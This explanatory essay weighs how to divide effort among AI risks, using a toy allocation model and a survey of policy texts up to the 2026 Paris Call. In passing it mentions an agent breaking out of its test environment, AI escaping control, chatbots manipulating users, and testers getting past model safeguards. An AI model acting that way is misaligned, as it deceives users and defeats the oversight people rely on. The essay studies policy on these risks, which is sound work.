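The formula assumes that the earliest effort is the most productive, but for some remedies later effort is more productive. A treaty limiting the most powerful AI may achieve little until every major developer has joined. Alignment research may be similar, if a half-finished method of controlling a superintelligence is no better than none.

Suppose that putting fewer than 80 units into A averts nothing, putting in 80 averts all 100 of its harm, and B stays as before. An equal split now averts only 55, all of it from B. The best plan puts 80 units into A and 20 into B, and averts about 138. If A needed 120 units, more than the whole budget of 100, the best plan would ignore it, however much harm it could do. With a threshold, a risk should get enough effort to reach it or none at all, and the worst policy is to put in a large amount that falls short.

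Vaccination is one example of when concentrating effort can do more good than spreading it. An epidemic can't take off in a town once enough people are immune. If each case would infect two others at the start, immunity in half the population is enough. Keeling and Shattock (2012), in *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine*, modelled two communities of 100,000 and 200,000 people with no contact between them. A small stockpile did the most good when all of it went to the smaller community, up to that community's threshold. With a somewhat larger stockpile, the best plan switched abruptly to giving every dose to the larger community.

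Keeling and Shattock call this policy arguably unethical, and they found that the best policy becomes more even as the model becomes more realistic. When people travel between the two communities, the best plan is closer to equal coverage. This matters for AI because its risks may also be connected.

### Does uncertainty favour spreading?

In the model, uncertainty about H is not enough reason to spread effort, though people often argue for spreading it because we don't know which danger is largest. Suppose A's harm is equally likely to be 20 or 180. The average is still 100, so the split that averts the most harm on average is still 66 to 34. Uncertainty can even favor putting everything into one risk. If there is a 99% chance that A's harm is 10 and a 1% chance that it is 200,000, the average is about 2,010 and the best split gives all the effort to A, although A is almost certainly the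 smaller risk.

Uncertainty matters more when people can reduce it before dividing their effort. If they could find out whether A's harm was 20 or 180, they would put 43 units on it in the first case and 74 in the second, and would avert about 125 on average instead of 122. It would be worth giving up nearly six of the 100 units to find out. So some effort should go to research into how large a danger is, although only a modest amount in this case. Such research is worth much more when the answer could change whether one risk should get all the effort.

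Working on a danger is also a way to learn about it. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagines a disease called x-pox that kills everyone who doesn't get the right treatment. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency can give everyone the same treatment, so that all live or all die, or give each treatment to half the population, so that half survive. The expected number of survivors is the same either way, and Manski thinks a reasonable person could choose either. But if the disease comes in two waves, splitting is clearly better, because the agency saves half of the first wave, sees which treatment worked, and then saves everyone in the second.

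For cases where nobody can defend a probability, Manski suggests minimising regret, the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. Suppose a fraud programme would avert 50 units of harm if it got the whole budget, and research on controlling AI would avert somewhere between 0 and 200. The share for the research that keeps the largest possible regret as small as it can be is

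(200 − 50)/(200 − 0) = 75%

The split changes as evidence comes in. In Manski's example from education, a school district first puts 32.5% of pupils on a new programme of unknown value, raises the share each year as results arrive, and ends at 100%. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) shows that this method always recommends some split when the better option is uncertain, unless there are large fixed costs or a moral objection to treating people differently. The result doesn't cover thresholds like the one in the treaty example, because they are fixed costs.

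Learning by trying several approaches also requires a danger that people can contain. One state can test a law on companion chatbots while others wait for the results. Manski notes that nobody can test a carbon policy this way, because emissions from one place affect the whole planet. An escaped superintelligence would also affect the whole planet. It is the risk people know least about, and they have less chance to learn about it from experience than about other risks.

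### How it differs from an investor's portfolio

The word "portfolio" suggests a misleading comparison with shares and bonds. An investor divides savings between two shares with the same expected return to reduce variance, which is how much the result may differ from the expected one, not to raise the expected return. Reducing variance matters to the investor because losing all your savings hurts more than doubling them helps.

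In the model of A and B, spreading effort raises the total harm averted from 86.5 to 122.3, even when nothing is uncertain. This gain comes entirely from falling returns. If each unit of effort always averted 2 on A and 3 on B, an equal split would avert 250 and putting everything on B would avert 300, so someone who wanted to prevent as much harm as possible would not spread their effort.

When Open Philanthropy explained why it funds several causes, it conceded that a donor who isn't worried about the risk of doing no good has a case for putting everything behind their best guess. It spread its own funding because it found several worldviews plausible and expected strongly diminishing returns. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* suggests that ten times as much money for one cause might do only about twice as much good. It adds that staff who know several fields can change course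 when the foundation changes its mind.

Caution can even favour concentrating effort on one risk. A person who dreads the worst outcome above everything else may want to put more into preventing extinction. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, prove something similar for disasters so costly to prevent that prevention makes the whole society poorer. A society that is averse enough to risk should prevent exactly one of them.

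In one of their examples, two future catastrophes would each halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and in the future, and is worth 40%, so each passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Yet preventing both is worse than preventing one, because the second 35% comes out of what is left after paying the first, when people can least afford it. In another example, with three catastrophes, the common-sense rule of dealing with the worst, then the next worst, gives the wrong answer. Society should prevent the first catastrophe if it can prevent only one, but the best plan is to prevent the second and third and leave the first alone.

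Spending on AI risk is now far too small for this effect to matter. It would begin to matter if governments spent a tenth of consumption on reducing AI risk, a level *The Economics of p(doom)* considers.

Funding safeguards from a ranked list can also work badly at ordinary budgets. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, argues that agencies which score remedies one by one and fund them from the top down get less protection than they could, because the remedies' uncertain effects are often correlated. Suppose the two highest-scoring safeguards against misuse rely on the same software to recognise dangerous requests. If that software fails, both safeguards fail, and a lower-scoring safeguard of a different kind would have been a better second purchase, for the same reason that investors diversify.

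### When present harms feed a catastrophe

So far A and B have been separate. Many people who study present harms think they are not. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential risk factor" for something that is not itself an existential catastrophe but makes one more likely, such as a war between great powers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI already has effects of this kind, and trace how they could work:

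- Recommendation software that spreads disinformation can weaken the public trust that a government needs in a pandemic.
- Rivalry between states over AI can lead developers to cut corners on safety, and can raise the chance of a nuclear war.
- Surveillance makes a permanent repressive regime more feasible, which counts as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even if everyone survives.

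*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. In the familiar "decisive" story, one superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. In the "accumulative" story, smaller harms build up until society can no longer absorb a shock. The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which no AI tries to take over. Deepfakes have ruined public trust, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe what their governments tell them, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

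One objection is that humanity has recovered from past collapses of civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that earlier civilisations were less tightly connected, and points to how fast COVID-19 disrupted the whole world. The pandemic shows how far a shock can travel, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Neither paper estimates how likely its pathways are.

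Even a weak link between A and B could change the arithmetic a great deal. Suppose some of A's harm can come about only through B, because the disinformation or hacking has to happen first, and direct work on A can't reach that part. If that share is 1%, the point at which all effort should go to A rises from 1,108 to about 1,376. If it is more than about 5%, some effort should always go to B, because B grows with A however large A becomes. (That threshold rises to about 40% if direct work on A would also shrink the share.) This is the best reply to the extinction-first case that doesn't require anyone to lower their estimate of extinction, but it depends on the size of that share, which nobody has measured.

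A precaution against one risk can also make another worse. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that keeping powerful models in a few hands to prevent misuse would concentrate power. Anyone dividing a budget among AI risks should count that harm against the precaution.

### One remedy for several risks

Some measures reduce several risks at once, and incident reporting may be one of them. If companies had to report what goes wrong with their systems, the same office could receive reports of a cloned voice, a hiring tool that rejects older applicants, and an agent that broke out of its test environment.

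A measure that reduces several risks at once can be the best use of additional effort even if it isn't the best remedy for any one of them. In the example, the best split leaves about 27 of A's harm and 11 of B's, and one more unit of specialised work on either averts just over 0.5. Suppose a unit of work on reporting removes 1.5% of the remaining harm from both. It averts about 0.40 on A and 0.16 on B, each less than specialised work would, but the total of nearly 0.57 is more than a unit of either kind of specialised work averts. An agency that drew up a separate list of remedies for each risk would never choose it. Martin and Pindyck allow for such shared measures when they treat nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism as one catastrophe that a single policy might avert.

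Some measures help much more with one kind of risk than another. Kasirzadeh thinks accumulating harms need many bodies that each watch one sector and pool their data, much as financial regulators look out for risks to the whole system. Sudden catastrophe, on this view, needs central control of advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. A register of incidents would help with accumulating harms but could do little about a system that gives no warning.

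Swoboda and colleagues set out a more ambitious argument, that shared remedies make special work on superintelligence unnecessary. On this argument, AI threatens our existence only because of human frailty, and we have good reasons to reduce that frailty anyway, so there is little need to spend much on AI takeover scenarios. They call the last step open to debate, and the model shows why. If reducing human frailty removed a third of A's harm, work on the remaining two-thirds could still offer the highest return of anything in the budget.

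### Can invented numbers justify anything?

The main objection is that nobody knows H or k for any AI risk. In the example, changing only A's harm produced a 66–34 split, a budget with nothing for B and a budget with nothing for A. A campaigner could choose the answer and then work back to the inputs. Clatterbuck (2024) demonstrates software for dividing money among causes in *Exploring Key Cases with the Portfolio Builder*, and admits that the values are intuitive and not rigorously vetted, and that a user's own views strongly influence the result.

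One reply is that a ranking without numbers relies on the same guesses but hides them, which makes them harder to dispute. An official who says that extinction obviously comes first has assumed that its H is huge and that money can reduce it. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, finds that rankings in words are inconsistent with proper calculations of risk, and prefers simple numerical models that managers then review.

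A better reply is to check how much errors in the guesses change the result. If A's harm is really 200 and planners thought it was 100, their 66–34 split still averts about 99% of what the best split would. In the original example, any plan that gives A between 50 and 80 units does nearly as well as the best one. Errors of a factor of two therefore hardly matter. But the argument over extinction involves factors of thousands, and for that case the table compares a bet on A with the 66–34 split.

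| A's true harm (H) | Averted with all effort on A | Averted with 66 on A, 34 on B | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 59.6 |
| 100 | 86.5 | 122.3 | 122.3 |
| 10,000 | 8,647 | 7,378 | 8,647 |

The split is much safer in proportional terms. It always averts at least about 84% of the best possible amount, while the bet on A can achieve almost nothing. The bet looks better in absolute terms, because its worst loss is about 59 units of harm and the split's is nearly 1,300. A person who is unsure whether A's harm is 1 or 10,000, and who wants to avert the most harm on average, should prefer the bet if the larger figure has more than about a 4% chance of being right. So the dispute is about whether the high estimates of extinction deserve even that much credence, and whether a budget should aim for the highest average or for a decent result whoever turns out to be right.

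Some researchers go further and recommend equal shares. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a mathematical result that, when all the options are highly and about equally uncertain, an even split gives close to the best possible worst-case outcome. AI risks don't fit that condition well, since banks know far more about fraud than anyone knows about superintelligence. The amount each risk gets also depends on how people draw up the list. Misuse gets a quarter of the money if it is one of four risks, but half if the list splits it into fraud, cyberattacks and weapons.

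Estimates of k are easier to improve than estimates of H. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a cyberattack into steps and estimates how much a language model helps with each, so that defenders can find the step where a little effort would block the most attacks. Experts can test a guess about one step against real intrusions, which they can't do with a guess about the end of the world. For the largest risks, analysts can only try many inputs and report which conclusions hold throughout, as Jones did.

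Another objection is that H puts deaths, lost jobs and violated rights on one scale, and some people think no such scale exists. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, allows for this possibility. According to its *Worldview Diversification*, it generally divides its money among moral outlooks by how credible it finds each one, and accepts that it will not maximise its impact by any single standard. This replaces guesses about harm with guesses about credibility that are no less arbitrary. But a government could use the idea without settling the philosophical question. It could reserve one share of its budget for protecting rights and another for preventing mass death, defend the shares in public, and use marginal returns only to choose among remedies within each.

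## Have broad approaches to AI risk done better in practice?

The case for spreading effort over several AI risks rests so far on a model with invented numbers. Since 2023, however, governments, companies and researchers have tried to deal with many risks at once. Whether they have done better than a narrow approach would depends on the measure, which could be how many dangers they cover, how many people they win over, whether anybody adopts their rules, or how much harm they prevent. These aims can conflict, since adding a danger to a text may drive away a signatory, and a text that everybody signs may change nothing. There is decent evidence on coverage and agreement, some on rules, and none yet on harm.

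### Broad efforts have narrowed

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned a shared scientific account of AI's risks, and its first edition, in January 2025, covered a wide range of them. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. It kept eight subjects: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and threats to people's ability to make their own choices. The writers reasoned that a careful review is most useful where the evidence is thinnest, at the frontier of what AI can do. They also expected a United Nations panel to take up the broader concerns.

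The UN panel covers seven domains, including human rights, the environment and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first project and co-chairs the second, so the division of labour was probably deliberate. Several narrow efforts can add up to a broad one if somebody checks for gaps. By contrast, when Britain's AI institute stopped working on bias, outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone else had taken it on.

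The EU's approach narrowed in a similar way. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, shows developers of the most powerful models how to meet their duties under the AI Act on "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from such models. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final version, in July 2025, names four that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company must also do its own search for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

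The companies' own safety frameworks are narrower still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies typically monitor two to four kinds of risk, and that only Google DeepMind covered all four that the evaluators suggested. Cohere, one of the few companies whose framework deals with discrimination, rejects radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of AI that copies itself.

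OpenAI and Meta publish their criteria for including a risk, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria exclude many harms before anyone looks at the evidence. Discrimination in hiring is not new, and the damage from a slow loss of jobs is not instantaneous and may be remediable. A company could fairly answer that its framework exists to decide whether to release a model, so it should cover dangers that a test can detect before release. That is a good reason for a short list in the framework, but readers could easily mistake the list for evidence that the omitted harms are small.

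### What a list of 24 risks is good for

For the MIT AI Risk Repository, Peter Slattery and colleagues instead collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and sorted most of them into 24 categories. The repository's coverage is clearly better than that of the lists it drew on. In the repository's first version, in 2024, the average list mentioned only about a third of the categories, so a ministry that had copied one of those lists would probably have missed most of the risks.

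It is hard to know where to start with a list that long, so some of the same researchers asked 272 experts to rate the 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The five risks rated most severe scored almost the same, between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. The experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carry on as usual, and at 5% or more for all 24 even with sensible precautions.

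The researchers note that many official risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Three-quarters of the listed risks meet that standard, so it gives an official with one budget little help in deciding which to address.

The figures also look too high when taken together. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. The researchers warn against combining the figures this way, because the outcomes are probably correlated. They also cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters did.

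Critics of long lists complain that the people who write them avoid choosing, and the ratings partly support this complaint. But the experts largely agreed on who should deal with the risks, which may matter more than how they ranked them. For nearly every risk, they assigned high responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. People who disagree about whether weapons or concentrated power is worse may still agree on who should act. The researchers warn, however, that when many parties share responsibility, it can end up that nobody takes it. They also propose having experts rate remedies by how well they work, which would be closer to a real choice.

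Another complaint is that long lists of risks dilute urgency. An official with 24 risks may do a little about each, which achieves nothing for a risk that needs a large effort before anything improves. The EU responded with two tiers, requiring companies to always assess four risks and to run an open-ended search for others. This keeps companies under pressure to address the four. It helps with the other risks only if companies take the search seriously, and nobody has published a comparison of how much work they do on each tier.

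One objection to a long list of risks is that it hides a ranking made by whoever drafted it. The 24 risks include harm to AI systems themselves, in case some of them can suffer. But the severity scale covered ten areas of harm, such as deaths, property damage and privacy, and AI systems could not be victims in any of them, so the choice of scale put this risk near the bottom before anybody rated it. The researchers rightly left it out of their charts and cautioned that its low scores don't show that experts think it unimportant.

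The way risks are grouped matters here too, as it does when people divide money equally among them. Six of the repository's categories concern society and the environment, and three concern malicious use. The number of experts who rated each risk also varied widely, from 34 for one risk to 163 for another.

Defenders of long lists can reply that a short list also hides a ranking, and hides more of it, because readers never see what the drafters left out. Drafters of either kind of list can fix this by publishing their reasons, as Daniels and Sabin wanted health insurers to do. AI companies do this poorly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had excluded a risk.

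### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

Some academics have looked for ways that people who rank AI risks differently could work together without settling their disagreement. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI*, argued that the division into two camps was a mistake because the problems are connected. Ways of making today's systems explainable and accountable may be useful for much more capable ones, and the institutions that handle present problems will probably handle later ones. This argument is persuasive to people who take both kinds of danger seriously, but it has little to offer critics who think superintelligence is a fantasy, since they see no later danger for present work to connect to.

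Stix and Maas (2021) made a more modest proposal in *Bridging the Gap*. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people agree on a measure without agreeing on why it is right. For example, people may all want to protect an endangered species even though one values it for its own sake, another hopes to get medicines from it and another thinks God made it.

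A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents could work in the same way. Someone who worries about unfair hiring software and someone who worries about rogue agents can both vote for it. They may disagree later, when somebody has to define an incident and hire ten inspectors. One will want the inspectors in personnel departments and the other will want them watching training runs, so they will again be arguing about which risk matters more. But by then there will be a rule and a budget, which is better for both of them than having neither.

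In *Resolving the Battle of Short- vs. Long-Term AI Risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) argue that people should evaluate a risk separately from the politics around it. For example, whether an AI system could escape control is a different question from whether talk of escape helps AI companies. They fear that if people focused on short-term risks and people focused on long-term risks can't have a proper discussion, nobody will manage either kind. Their advice is about how to argue, so it is hard to test, but it does explain why so many exchanges about "distraction" go nowhere when one side gives the probability of a risk and the other responds by questioning that side's motives.

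Recent coalitions show that people from both camps will sign the same document. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, include the campaign group Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute, which fear catastrophe, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. These groups would probably not agree on which AI danger is the real one, but the declaration's stated purpose, keeping humans in charge of AI, gives each of them a reason to sign. However, the organisations on its page include no government and none of the leading AI developers, so most of those who agreed would not have to act on it themselves.

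The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations backed it. Its passage on dangers includes engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations, but not extinction. In the comments on *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader was disappointed by this. Another wondered whether extinction was too vague for such a text, since a catastrophe might well look like the gradual, unchecked growth in AI's autonomy that the call describes.

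That reply is a good example of incomplete agreement. Someone who thinks extinction is the main danger gives up the word "extinction" but keeps the measures that might prevent it. The drawback is that people who read only the call wouldn't learn how bad some of its supporters think things could get.

### What the Paris Call gained and lost

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, is a better test because both governments and AI developers signed it. The table compares it with earlier texts.

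| Text | Who signed | Dangers it names |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks, with a mention of rights, fairness and privacy |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Unequal access, and effects on work and the environment |
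| Red Lines call, September 2025 | Individuals and organisations | A wide range, from pandemics to unemployment |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine countries by 10 November, and ten companies at the signing | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control |

The list of signatories was still changing after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out the Japanese company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists. Google, Meta, the United States and China are on neither, although Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

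Nine is a small number. Seven weeks earlier, leaders from more than 20 countries, France not among them, had called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

The Paris Call is broad only in that it covers both harm by people who misuse AI and harm from AI that escapes control. People who worry about one often argue with people who worry about the other. The call does not mention dangers to jobs, children, the environment or equal treatment. The civil-society signatories on the Canadian list fit this focus. They are Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French institute of international relations, and none is known mainly for work on discrimination or labour.

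Within that range, the text gives different signatories different reasons to support it, much as Stix and Maas recommended, so a minister who wants growth and a researcher who fears loss of control could both sign it. It presents independent testing as a way to build trust so that more people adopt AI, and clear legal responsibility as a source of "legal certainty" for companies.

The drawback is that the developers' promises are loosely worded. They will support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows hardly any outside testing today could claim that it is keeping this promise. They also agree to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which commits them to little in a country whose authorities have set none.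 They see value in exploring whether a mechanism for sharing information about incidents would help.

Some of the promises are firmer. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use, and governments commit to safe channels for whistleblowers. Both would help with more than one danger. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, thinks it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments or how much they can achieve without the United States and China.

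No draft is public, so outsiders can't tell which sentences the organisers gave up to get which signatures. Differences between the published versions may reflect some late bargaining or editing. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both include a request for urgent results on "verification", but the Canadian version omits the word.

The Paris Call cites as groundwork the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised there to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The Paris Call has fewer companies and, as Stanciuc points out, no shared limits on risk. Such limits were what the Red Lines campaign wanted most. The French safety group CeSIA, which helped to organise that campaign,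 complained that the Paris Call was too weak.

By these two measures, the Paris Call has less content and fewer signatures than the Seoul commitments, so it did not simply trade content for signatures. It does include governments and companies in one text, while the Seoul commitments were promises by companies alone.

The United States refused to sign the February 2025 statement, and the usual explanation was its language on inclusion. Britain also refused, but because it wanted more on national security. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from a British defence think tank, reports that several other countries from the Bletchley process had also refused by the end of the day. The 2026 text has no language on inclusion and is almost entirely about security, and Britain signed it but the United States still did not. Two texts are too few to prove much, but they suggest that whether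 a text covers social harms matters less to the United States than whether it wants an international agreement at all.

### Has breadth reduced any harm?

Nobody knows, because no study compares harm under broad and narrow approaches to AI risk, and the measures are so new that there has been little time for one. It is a little easier to judge which approach has produced lasting rules, but neither is clearly ahead. California and New York passed narrow laws on the most advanced models, while President Biden's much broader order lasted only about 15 months.

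Researchers could still compare broad and narrow approaches, because companies have changed which risks they track at different times. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its safety framework, while Google DeepMind started tracking harmful manipulation. Researchers could count cases in which each company's chatbots manipulated users, before and after the change. Suppose DeepMind's rate fell from 40 cases per 100 million users to 25, while the rate at a company that changed nothing fell from 38 to 34. The second company's drop of 4 is a rough estimate of how much DeepMind's rate would have fallen anyway, so the broader framework might account for the other 11.

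Some of the data exist. The World Internet Conference has sorted the OECD's records of AI incidents by type of harm, up to the end of August 2026. But those records come from news reports, so recorded incidents would rise at any company that journalists started to watch more closely, even if actual incidents did not. The researchers would also need the number of users, which companies know but seldom publish in enough detail. And a lawsuit may lead a company both to add a danger to its framework and to change its behaviour in other ways.

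The method can't work for dangers that haven't yet caused cases to count, such as engineered pandemics or a lasting loss of control. For those, researchers could measure something that comes before the harm. They could have outside testers attack models from companies with long and short lists of risks, and record how often the testers get past the safeguards for listed and unlisted risks. If companies with long lists did worse on weapons, that would support the claim that breadth dilutes effort. If they did equally well on weapons and better on everything else, that would be the first real evidence that a longer list protects people.
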